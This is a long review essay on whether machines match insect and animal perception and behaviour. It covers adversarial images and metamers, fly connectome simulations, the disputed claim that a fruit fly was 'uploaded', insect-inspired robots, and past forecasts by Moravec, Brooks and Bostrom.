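| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 people | 200 ms | 30 for the main results | About 90% of answers changed |

A change of size 30, spread evenly over the picture, shifts every number in it by about 20 levels out of 255. Guo and colleagues note that above a size of 20, anyone can change what people report by pasting in an object, without using a network. This makes Gaziv's result harder to interpret, because if a picture of a dog now contains a convincing bird, a person who answers "bird" isn't wrong. The effect was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so haste doesn't explain it, but we would also expect this if the picture had really become a picture of something else.

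People needed about twice as much alteration as a network with adversarial training before their answers changed as often. The gap between people and standard networks is far larger, so the usual picture of robust brains and fragile machines partly reflects how engineers trained the machines.

### Searching for weaknesses in a brain

An attacker can inspect a network's parameters to calculate which of an image's 150,528 numbers to raise and which to lower, try the result, and repeat. Guo and colleagues ran 100 separate searches of at least 250 steps each to measure how sensitive each artificial unit was to a picture. In a monkey, an experimenter who changed one number at a time and allowed a fifth of a second per picture would need more than eight hours for one pass through a single photograph, and the natural variability of the neurons would hide the effect of each change. Adding random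 noise doesn't help much either, for the reason explained in the panda example.

A brain could therefore have many such weaknesses that no one has found. Vision scientists had studied these monkey neurons for decades and thought them unlikely to respond to such small changes, until a better search showed that they did. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, that makes some mistakes under ordinary noise must be vulnerable to adversarial images if its input consists of enough numbers.

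None of this proves that people would be as easy to mislead as a standard network if someone could tailor the alterations to their brains. The omelette experiment made a fairer comparison by also testing a network that had not been used to design the alterations, so the attack was indirect for both. The network was still misled far more often than people were. But image classifiers are probably more like each other than like people, so even this comparison somewhat favours people.

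The choice of test pictures can create a similar bias without any attack. In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise them, then measured how much recognition fell at the last step. If 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise the next smaller one, the gap is 0.7. The gap averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines, which the researchers took as evidence that people use features that machines don't. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports that when a machine's failures determined the crops instead, the gap was small for people and larger for the machine.

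These experiments involved people and monkeys, so the results may not apply to insects or rodents. guicost estimated that the bees in the picture-matching maze saw about 20 by 20 pixels, or 1,200 numbers with three colours. In the weighted-sum example, the attack on a full-sized photograph is about 390 times as effective as random noise of the same size. With 1,200 numbers, it would be only about 35 times as effective. A bee's poor eyesight might therefore protect it from this kind of attack, but would also make it worse at recognising things.

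### Pictures that only a network recognises

Adversarial pictures show that some networks respond to differences people can't see. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked instead for differences that are obvious to people but don't affect a network's response. Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but have the same effect on an observer. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light.

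The researchers started with random noise and adjusted it until the activity at one stage of a network almost exactly matched the activity that a natural photograph produced there. Since every later stage depends on that one, the network also gave the same answer. People then said which of 16 kinds of object the picture showed. When the match was at an early stage, the result looked like the photograph and people recognised it. When it was at a late stage, their answers were close to chance, and many of the pictures looked like static. This happened with all ten of the standard vision networks in the main tests, with two speech networks tested on sounds, and with networks that had learned without labels.

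Other networks mostly failed to recognise the pictures too. Each network therefore seems to be insensitive to its own particular set of differences, so the contrast isn't simply between machines in general and people. Adversarial training made the pictures more recognisable, but never as recognisable as natural ones.

People might have peculiar metamers of their own. Feather and colleagues can't rule this out, because making a human metamer by their method would require access to human brain activity. They argue against it because changes in training and design greatly reduced the problem in networks, so it isn't an unavoidable feature of recognition. This shows that a system can have fewer such metamers, but it doesn't show that people have few. *MAME* takes a step towards a direct test by using people's responses to search for human metamers.

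The result is stronger evidence about how networks work than about how well they perform, because a camera is very unlikely to record the particular static that a network classifies as a panda.

### The changes people ordinarily meet

Defenders of brains can argue that people are robust to the changes they ordinarily meet, such as dim light or an odd angle, and have never had to cope with noise calculated to mislead them. This is a good reason not to call people brittle because of Gaziv's pictures, but it also applies to a network trained on ordinary photographs. The defence is weaker for machines in practice, because a machine in use may have attackers who can study a copy of it. Some insects also have adversaries that deceive them, though these deceptions evolve much more slowly. Certain orchids, for example, have evolved flowers that male wasps try to mate with.

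If the comparison leaves out calculated attacks, it should use alterations that nobody designed to mislead a particular system. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. Some pictures had noise, low contrast or false colours, and others were sketches, silhouettes or photographs made to look like paintings. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 kinds of object, in 85,120 trials altogether.

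The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. These included the repainted photographs, and Rohin Shah had expected a network to fail on that kind of picture and a bee to succeed. People did better on the other five sets: sketches, silhouettes, edges alone, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks improved most when they were trained on more photographs, up to 940 million instead of about one million. People might have done better with more time, and the networks with the largest training sets had probably already seen some pictures like those in the tests, such as grey or low-contrast ones.

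Training networks to resist attacks did not make them robust to random damage or rotation. The more adversarial training a network had, the worse it coped with random damage to pictures, and rotating pictures by 90 degrees roughly halved its accuracy. A single brittleness score would hide the fact that a network can become less brittle under one kind of change and more brittle under another.

Even networks with human accuracy made mistakes on different pictures. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree about 90.5% of the time by chance, counting pictures that both get right and pictures that both get wrong. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measured agreement beyond chance:

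error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers agree on 95% of pictures, their consistency is about 0.47, and if they agree on 90.5%, it is zero. Averaged over all 17 sets, every network was much less consistent with people than people were with each other, while most networks made much the same mistakes as other networks. On sketches, a few networks with very large training sets came close to human consistency.

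The accuracy results weaken the old claim that machine vision fails badly when an image is altered in any way. But they date from 2021 and are a poor guide to how the multimodal models of 2026, which process both images and text, would compare with people.

### What a match with brain recordings shows

Some researchers argue that networks must see somewhat as brains do, because their activity predicts the activity of neurons. To measure this, they show the same pictures to an animal and a network, and find the weighted sum of the network's units that best predicts how strongly a neuron fires. They then test the prediction on new pictures:

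share explained = 1 − (variation in firing that the prediction misses / total variation in firing)

A high score shows that the network contains information that can predict the neuron's response to pictures like those in the test, but not that the two respond to the same thing. If the cows in the test all stand on grass, a unit that responds to grass will predict the activity of a neuron that responds to cows.

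Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made an objection of this kind in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), arguing that good predictions on collections of pictures don't show which features produce them, and that models should have to explain experiments that change one feature at a time. The metamers support this objection. The first five vision networks that Feather and colleagues tested included those ranked first, second and fourth on a widely used benchmark of brain similarity, and all five treated unrecognisable static as equivalent to a photograph. Across 26 networks, the similarity scores had no statistically reliable relation to how recognisable the metamers were.

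The attacks on neurons provide better evidence of similarity than the scores do. Guo and colleagues used a network to predict how a monkey's neurons would respond to specific changes in a picture, and the neurons' firing changed as predicted. A network that had merely picked up on grass would be unlikely to predict this. The success was partial, since the researchers had to keep correcting the network with new recordings. The experiment also used small changes to natural photographs, whereas the metamers are very different from any photograph, and a network can match a brain well on one kind of image and badly on the other.

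*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms* (2023) is a reply to Bowers and colleagues. The other experiments give its proposal some support. Larger training sets made networks' mistakes on sketches more like people's, and adversarial training brought networks' sensitivity closer to that of people and monkeys. But neither change has been enough to make a network's late-stage metamers as recognisable to people as natural pictures.

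## Rebuilding insect nervous systems and bodies

Predicting how a few of a monkey's neurons respond to a picture falls far short of reproducing what an animal does. Insects are small enough that researchers can try to reproduce the whole animal. If machines have reached the level of insects, someone should be able to build a simulated or physical machine that behaves like an insect. Success would be stronger evidence than failure, because a team that fails to copy a fly may still build a machine that does more than a fly can.

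Researchers can copy an animal's wiring and see what it does, or they can train any convenient network until a simulated body moves like the animal's. Many recent projects mix the two, so it matters which parts come from measurements of an animal and which come from training.

### What the worm's map leaves out

The roundworm *C. elegans* was the natural place to start because it has only 302 neurons, though it isn't an insect. Biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986, but the map leaves out much of how the neurons behave, so it wasn't enough to simulate the worm well.

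A wiring map, or connectome, records which neurons connect and through how many synapses. The worm's map doesn't show whether a connection excites the next neuron or inhibits it. Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B, which makes a muscle contract. Stimulating A bends the worm if A excites B but lets the muscle relax if A inhibits B, and the map looks the same in both cases. Even if each neuron had the same effect on everything it connects to, 302 neurons would allow 2³⁰², or about 10⁹¹, combinations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Other experiments can determine whether many of the connections excite or inhibit, but the map also omits the strength of every synapse and how each neuron turns its input into output.

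A wiring map also leaves out chemical signals that travel outside the synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites recordings from worms in which the wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spread. Worms also learn, and a map shows their connections at one moment but not the rules by which those connections change.

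Knowing a nervous system's wiring therefore narrows down what it might do but doesn't show exactly what it does. Some modellers have tried to fill the gap by fitting whole-brain models of the worm to recordings of its neurons, according to *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*.

### A fly brain without training

The FlyWire project published the full wiring of a fruit fly's brain in October 2024. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, this took hundreds of scientists and a worldwide community of proofreaders six years, and doing the same for a mouse may take another 10 to 15 years. Software also estimated from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases. This gave fly modellers a reasonable guess at whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, which the worm's map lacked.

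Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation of 127,400 neurons, using the integrate-and-fire type of model:

1. When a neuron fires, every neuron it connects to receives an input of 0.275 millivolts per synapse, positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits.
2. The input fades within a few milliseconds. Meanwhile the receiving neuron's voltage moves towards it: change in voltage per millisecond = (input − (voltage − resting voltage)) / 20.
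3. If the voltage climbs from its resting level of −52 millivolts to −45, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

For example, one spike through 100 synapses gives an input of 27.5 millivolts. The input fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, short of the 7 the neuron needs to fire. Two such spikes at the same moment would make it fire.

The 0.275 was the only number the researchers were free to choose. They took the wiring from the map and the other values from earlier measurements and models of flies, and they did not train the model.

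They first tested it on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When the researchers made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one simulation out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's real wiring.

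Next they compared the model with living flies on 106 types of neuron. They genetically modified the flies so that light would switch on one chosen type at a time, then watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would move it, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did.

The model was right about 101 of the 106 neuron types, or 95%. This overstates how well the model did, because most types don't move the proboscis, and answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. A more informative result is that the model found ten of the 14 types that do move it, with one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% were right, or 84% excluding this screen.

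The best evidence for the model is an unexpected prediction about Ir94e neurons, a little-understood group of taste neurons in flies that respond to low levels of salt. Earlier work suggested that their activity attracts flies. In the model, they instead inhibited MN9, but too weakly to cancel the response to strong sugar. Both effects then appeared in living flies.

The model also did well on grooming, which a fly starts when something disturbs its antennae. Two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to a neuron that helps trigger grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly excited that neuron, although the synapse counts alone would lead one to expect both groups to excite it. Recordings from flies showed the same result as the model.

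Some of the model's errors arise because its neurons are all silent until something stimulates them. In a living brain, a neuron can make another fire by inhibiting a third that was holding it back, but inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also has no hunger or hormones and can't learn. It traces how a taste leads to a command to a muscle, which is much less than what a fly does in a minute of looking for food.

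### Wiring trained on a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, using training to fill in what the wiring data left out. They took the wiring from older maps of small pieces of this system and assumed that the pattern repeats across the eye, which gave the model 45,669 neurons of 64 types.

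The researchers didn't know how fast each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or how strong a single synapse is between any two types. Because neurons of the same type shared these values, only 734 numbers were unknown, compared with well over a million without the map. The researchers trained these numbers, with a small additional network to read the result, until the model could estimate movement in video sequences. They used no recordings of neurons in the training.

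The researchers then compared the network's neurons with those in 26 earlier studies. Some cells in a fly's visual system respond mainly when a spot gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. The typical prediction from the ten best networks was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference biologists know. The researchers also correctly identified two families of cells, T4 and T5, as detectors of the direction of motion.

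The model needed both the full wiring and training. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, it still distinguished cells that respond to brightening from those that respond to darkening, but it did poorly on motion direction. It also predicted the neurons' responses poorly when it was trained with only a rough map of which cell types connect.

Even wiring and training together didn't always determine how a cell behaved. The researchers trained 50 networks in the same way and looked at T4c, a cell that responds most strongly to upward motion in living flies. In some networks it responded most strongly to upward motion, in others to downward motion, and in others it had no preference. The average error on the video task was 5.297 in the first group, 5.316 in the second and 5.357 in the third, so networks with the cell's preference reversed were only about 0.4% worse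 than those with it correct. A copy can evidently do its job almost as well as the best ones with part of its mechanism reversed. Without recordings from real flies, the small difference in error would have been the only sign of the reversal.

### A body to control

In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) started with the body. They built an anatomically detailed fly body in a physics simulator and used reinforcement learning to train an ordinary artificial neural network to move it. The training used recordings of real flies walking and flying (Janelia, *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*), and the virtual fly can follow complicated paths and steer its flight by sight. The body and the recorded movements came from biology, but the controller contains none of a fly's wiring. By the distinction drawn at the start, the virtual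 fly matches real flies in behaviour but not in mechanism.

In February 2026 a group at Tsinghua University tried to combine body and wiring. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the FlyWire map as the controller for the same simulated body. They fixed the strength of each connection from its number of synapses. Training set everything else:

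- a network that feeds the senses into the brain
- another that turns the brain's output into movement
- a rule, shared by all neurons, for updating their activity
- a list of numbers for each neuron, standing for properties nobody has measured.

The model learned first by imitating ordinary networks that could already control the body, and then by reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues trained three other controllers in the same way and measured how far each strayed from the intended angle as it walked:

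| Controller | Error walking straight at 3 cm/s | Error in a fast turn at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring | 5.6° | 8.3° |
| Fly wiring, shuffled | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Ordinary network | 7.2° | 13.9° |
| Random wiring | 11.3° | 125.4° |

The shuffled version kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections, so its larger errors suggest that something about the fly's particular pattern of wiring helps. Jin and colleagues conclude that the wiring drives stable walking. That seems too strong, since the shuffled network stayed within 14 degrees and all the networks had learned from an ordinary one.

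It is also odd that this wiring helps with walking, because FlyWire covers only the brain and a fly can walk without its head. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports on two 2026 studies that locate the circuit for the rhythm of walking in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. The model therefore uses brain wiring for a job that a fly does mostly with another part of its nervous system. It also treats glutamate as excitatory, although glutamate often inhibits neurons in a fly's brain. A version without the measured connection strengths still beat the shuffled, random and ordinary networks. I think the model probably does well because brain wiring has some general structure that makes a network easier to train, not because it controls walking as a fly does.

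### The fly that a company "uploaded"

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating beside a display of neural activity. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reproduces the announcement, which said that the emulated brain's "own circuit dynamics" drove the behaviour and that the underlying brain model had predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the result of Shiu's screen of 106 types of neuron, which concerned a single movement of the proboscis.

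The company's later account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
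4. Ready-made controllers move the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

Other groups had built the brain model and the body, and the controllers could already make the body walk before Eon Systems connected anything to them. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects movement. They used only a handful of these neurons, while a real fly has over 1,000. Eon calls the simulated vision somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does.

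The demonstration showed that a published model of a fly's brain can exchange signals with a simulated body and select among a few actions, but not that the model produces those actions. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from the same month, notes that the program simulated none of the roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord. It adds that a short script that grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar, and otherwise walks would give much the same video. Running such a script alongside the brain model would have been an easy and useful control.

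Some of Eon's natural allies objected too. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* called for agreed criteria of success. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. If so, as the essay says, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it.

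### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington responded with *The digital sphinx*. They connected a network based on the worm's wiring to a fly's body through artificial networks, which they trained by reinforcement learning to reproduce a fly's walk. The body walked, even though worms have no legs. Brunton told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that "we need to be really careful in interpreting this kind of work".

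The preprint's reviewers mostly agreed with the warning but found the experiment incomplete. Brunton and colleagues had argued that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's wiring, because all the learning happens in the trained part. One reviewer replied that they should run that test. Two others noted that a worm crawls rhythmically, so its wiring might supply a rhythm useful for walking.

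The criticism applies better to Jin's model than to Eon's fly. Eon connected the brain to the legs by hand, whereas Jin and colleagues put trained networks on both sides of the brain, as the sphinx does. But they also ran the comparisons that the sphinx's reviewers wanted, and the real wiring did better than shuffled wiring. A consistent difference of this kind is at least some evidence about the brain in the middle, while walking alone is almost none, because the body can also walk with a worm's brain there.

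Modellers may soon have fewer gaps to fill by training. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026. The map shows many local circuits that coordinate behaviour together, which is evidence against the idea that the brain issues every command.

### Robots that borrow from insects

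A robot can be useful without being a faithful copy of a fly. In *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, Marshall and Barron (2024) argue that insects are a better guide to building independent robots than the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. James Marshall, a professor at the University of Sheffield, has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he co-founded Opteran, a company that makes navigation systems modelled on bees.

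Marshall and Barron's strongest argument is about computing power. A bee navigates over several kilometres with a brain of about one cubic millimetre. A robot needs a substantial graphics chip to run even a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, and a connection to a data centre to use larger ones. A good object-detection network has only 10 to 80 million parameters. Marshall and Barron say language models are four orders of magnitude larger than such networks, but this is true only when the largest language models are compared with the smallest detection networks. Their own figures give a range from a hundredfold to about 40,000-fold.

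They attribute the bee's efficiency to the structure of its brain. A transformer repeats the same kind of block many times and has to learn nearly everything from data, while an insect's brain has specialised parts. One part, for instance, processes the pattern of polarised light in the sky and passes the result to a ring of neurons that tracks which way the insect is facing. Another part uses this heading to locate objects around the animal. Much of the geometry is already in the wiring, so the bee doesn't have to learn it.

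The comparison of training times is less fair. Marshall and Barron contrast the long training of transformers with the learning of bees, which they say fly without practice and need just twenty minutes of flight around the hive to navigate well. But they also say that evolution has "massively 'pre-trained'" animal brains. If so, the bee's twenty minutes should be compared with the time an already trained robot needs to learn its way around a new building, and Marshall and Barron give no figure for that.

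They also argue that transformers work unreliably outside their training data and don't reason. The first point matters for a machine that can hurt somebody, but they don't report testing bees and robots under the same changes, and insects go wrong too, as mayflies and lamp-trapped moths show. The second point looks weaker now, since language models reached gold-medal standard on olympiad mathematics the following year. This is hard to describe as merely matching inputs to outputs, though it doesn't make a robot safe around people.

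Marshall and Barron themselves credit transformers with striking early advances in controlling humanoid robots, handling objects and responding to ordinary language. Academic and industrial groups had already built robots that used transformers to turn sensor readings into actions, mostly for navigation and dexterous tasks. These robots have different strengths from insects. A bee can't follow a spoken request, and its ability to navigate would be little help in sorting a drawer. The article dates from 2024, so its account of the robots' costs and failures may no longer apply to the best ones.

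The evidence for insect-inspired robots is promising but thin. Kahn (2022), in *Why honeybees may be the key to better robots and drones*, reports Opteran's claim that its system can navigate with one kilobyte of memory, while a typical mapping system needs 5 to 250 megabytes per square metre. The company didn't say how large an area its kilobyte covers, and it was keeping much of the technology secret while it applied for patents. It had tried its systems on several machines, including drones, mining robots and a dog-like robot. More recently, according to MaBouDi, researchers tested a system called Bee-Nav on small robots, which travelled away from home and found their way back using only a compact neural memory.

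### Which abilities have machines matched?

The closest matches so far are in different places for different abilities:

| Insect ability | Closest match | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and flying | Simulation, with trained controllers | The control doesn't come from the fly's own wiring |
| Reacting to taste and touch | Simulation, with real wiring | No hunger, hormones or learning |
| Detecting motion | Simulation, with real wiring and training | Only one of the visual system's jobs |
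| Finding the way home | Hardware, in small robots | Bees do it over kilometres, among many other tasks |
| A full day's foraging, with learning and signals to nestmates | Neither | The abilities have to work together in one system |

*Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, reports that simulated flies can also follow an odour plume. Drones fly and steer in the real world, though with bodies and motors very unlike an insect's.

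The last row of the table gives sceptics their strongest remaining argument. Bee-Nav gets a robot home, the moth-based network from the comparison with image classifiers learns digits from a few examples, and Vaxenburg's fly walks and flies. A bee does the equivalent of all three on one trip, and then tells other bees where it went. Joining these parts is difficult, and Eon's engineers had to decide by hand how a neuron's firing should affect a leg.

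Matching recorded movements is also weak evidence that a controller is robust. A fly that loses a leg changes the way it walks, but a simulated fly whose controller was trained on intact flies might fall over. Removing a leg from the simulated body would be an easy way to test this.

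## Forecasts that machines would pass through insect, mouse and monkey levels

Nobody has yet built a machine that does everything a bee or a fly does, but researchers have called their machines insect-like since the 1980s. Some of them expected machines to progress from insect level to mouse, monkey and human levels as computers became more powerful. Several of the dates they gave have passed, so we can now check how well this sequence predicted progress.

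### Moravec's timetable

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that AI mainly lacked computing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he wrote that many early researchers had suspected their machines were much too small, but that the field had since stopped discussing the problem, partly for fear of losing funding. Limited computing power also slowed his own Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that steered by camera. In 1979 it took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

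In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec judged that laboratory computers had become about as powerful as the nervous systems of insects. He called the behaviour of the best machines "insectlike" and expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

Moravec explained how he converted brains into computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job:

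1. The retina checks for edges and movement at about a million points in each image, and processes about ten images a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each of these detections.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1 million × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (one MIPS is a million instructions per second).
4. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

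He expected cheap computers to reach this level, 100 million MIPS or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, in the 2020s. That was a good forecast, since by 2020 a single graphics chip could do about that many arithmetic operations a second.

Moravec's book *Robot* (1999) gave dates for four generations of general-purpose robots:

| Expected date | Computing power | Comparable animal | What the robots would do |
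|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,000 MIPS | Lizard | Carry out a range of simple chores by following programs |
| 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learn on the job from reward and punishment |
| 2030 | 3 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearse a task in simulation before trying it |
| 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reason abstractly |

Each generation has about 30 times the computing power of the one before, equivalent to doubling every two years for a decade. Chips reached the power in the last row about 20 years early, while the robots fell behind the forecast. Most household robots on sale in 2010 did a single chore, such as vacuuming, and in 2020 no shop sold a robot that learned new household jobs from reward and punishment.

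### Brooks's walking robots

While Moravec worked down from the human brain, Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to start with insects and work up. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he pointed out that evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects and only another 450 million to get from insects to people. He concluded that moving around and reacting to the world must be the hard part, and language and reasoning should be fairly simple once a machine could do that.

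Brooks's best-known robot, Genghis, had six legs and weighed about a kilogram. It had 57 small programs, none of which contained a plan for walking. One program lifted the legs in turn, and another swung forward any leg that was in the air. Whenever a leg swung forward, the legs on the ground pushed back slightly, so the body advanced. Brooks then added programs without removing the earlier ones. Some lifted a leg higher when it hit an obstacle, and others made the robot walk towards warm objects, so it followed people.

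Genghis could cross rough ground, which few robots of its time could do, but it couldn't learn, feed itself or find its way home. In *From Earwigs to Humans* (1997), Brooks described this line of work as an attempt to match how insects move and navigate, and acknowledged that hardly anyone had tried to make such robots handle objects in more than trivial ways.

In 1993 Brooks's group began building Cog, a robot with a human-like upper body, without first making a robot mouse or monkey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 2007 that Cog had achieved none of its goals and was in a museum. Because the project skipped the intermediate animals, it is a poor test of the forecast that machines would pass through insect, mouse and monkey levels. But the insect stage had not provided the foundation that Brooks's argument from evolution called for.

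Brooks has since become much more cautious. In January 2018 he published a list of predictions with dates, including one that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, about sixty years after Genghis.

### Insect-level computers in the 1970s

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that computers in the 1970s had computing power comparable to that of insects and "also achieved approximately insect-level intelligence."

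The remark was part of an explanation that blamed AI's disappointing results on weak hardware. If that was the cause, better hardware would remove it. Bostrom quotes Moravec, who wrote that AI had been stuck for several decades at "insect brain power of 1 MIPS". Computers became cheaper, but budgets shrank just as fast. AI researchers went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Their computing power did not grow until the 1990s, when it increased from 10 MIPS on a personal computer in 1993 to over 100 in 1997.

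One MIPS looks too low for most insects, even by Moravec's own method. If the human brain's 1.5 million cubic millimetres are equivalent to 100 million MIPS, a bee's brain, at about one cubic millimetre, comes to about 67 MIPS. Personal computers passed that level between 1995 and 1997. Counting neurons and synapses gives a much higher figure, because insects pack many small neurons into little space. The central estimate for a bee was 13 billion operations a second, or roughly 13,000 MIPS. The same method gave about 3 million operations a second for a roundworm with 302 neurons, so a one-MIPS computer of the 1970s would have had about a third of a worm's computing power. An instruction differs slightly from an operation on decimal numbers, but far too little to explain so large a gap.

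Bostrom gave no evidence that the programs of the time behaved like insects, and the Stanford Cart's five-hour run suggests that at least one of them didn't. But his argument requires only that the machines were much too weak for human-level AI. He repeated that point in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, which calls the hardware of the sixties and seventies "pitifully inadequate".

His own forecasts concerned the human brain, and he took Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second as the low estimate. For the high one, he multiplied out the brain's signals:

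10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷, or roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second

The rate of 100 signals a second is at least a hundred times the rate Carlsmith later settled on. At one signal a second, the same calculation gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts were right. He noted in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018.

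His predictions about software were less accurate. He made what he called a wild guess that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain works for engineers to use the same principles. He also thought that backpropagation, the usual way of calculating how to adjust each parameter in a network, worked for a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well. Engineers now use it to train the largest language models, on hardware that arrived on schedule. By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) by 2033 at under 50%.

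### Do earlier claims count against later ones?

In a 2021 debate among forecasters about this history, one recalled often hearing, a few years earlier, that AI systems had recently reached roughly the intelligence of insects, at about the time computers reached an insect's computing power. People took the coincidence as a reason to expect human-level AI fairly soon.

He thought this had persuaded some people more than it should have. Nobody had defined "insect-level intelligence" or examined the argument closely, and clever people had formed the same impression before. Bostrom had dated insect-level machines to the 1970s, Moravec had dated them to the 1980s, and Brooks had thought his robots were close enough to insects to move on to humans. If people in each generation think their own machines match insects, that impression is poor evidence that the machines do.

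Another participant replied that these weren't serious claims. Bostrom might have been joking, using "insect-level" to mean "pretty dumb", and Moravec may have been thinking of particular insect behaviours, such as flying towards lights. The participant added that Bostrom's wider argument had held up well, because he blamed AI's failures on small computers shortly before large ones revived neural networks.

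The first forecaster partly accepted this. He still thought Brooks had meant the comparison very seriously and Moravec hadn't just been joking, but he agreed that the history is weaker evidence against a claim that someone has defined and tested. He gave guicost's comparison of bees with an image classifier as a promising example.

However, the defender of the newer claims admitted that his own impression that simulated robots had caught up with insects came from watching videos and reading a few chapters about how insects learn, so he grouped it with Brooks's. He also thought that somebody could have written the comparison with bees in the 1990s and concluded that computer vision had already reached the level of a bee, since the bees' score in the maze was fairly unimpressive. If he was right, that test couldn't have separated the insect-level machines of 2021 from those of a generation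 earlier.

The discussion had begun with a complaint about the phrase "outside view". It originally meant reference class forecasting, which uses the outcomes of similar past cases as a starting estimate for a new one. For example, someone who bought Christmas presents late in nine of the last ten years will probably be late again. But people had come to use the phrase for much else, including deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound strange, so the opening post recommended dropping it and naming the method being used. One participant worried that people would just call everything reference class forecasting instead. He proposed that a new case belongs in the class only if it differs from the old cases no more than they differ from each other, and that otherwise the comparison is just an analogy.

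Moravec's graph, Brooks's robots and Bostrom's sentence differ a great deal from each other, and three cases are far too few to give an error rate. Nobody has checked any of them against insects in a way that both sides would accept. It seems fairer to treat the history as a warning against describing a machine by the one insect behaviour it resembles. Testing a machine on many insect tasks avoids that mistake, but even a careful measurement on one task does not. The measurement may also be wrong, as guicost's figure for the network was by a factor of about 50.

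### First steps

Hubert Dreyfus thought people were too quick to assume that a machine reaching the level of an insect would be progress towards human intelligence. His paper *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) uses the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the habit of treating limited early success as evidence that a project will eventually succeed. Dreyfus wrote that someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. His brother Stuart compared the habit to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

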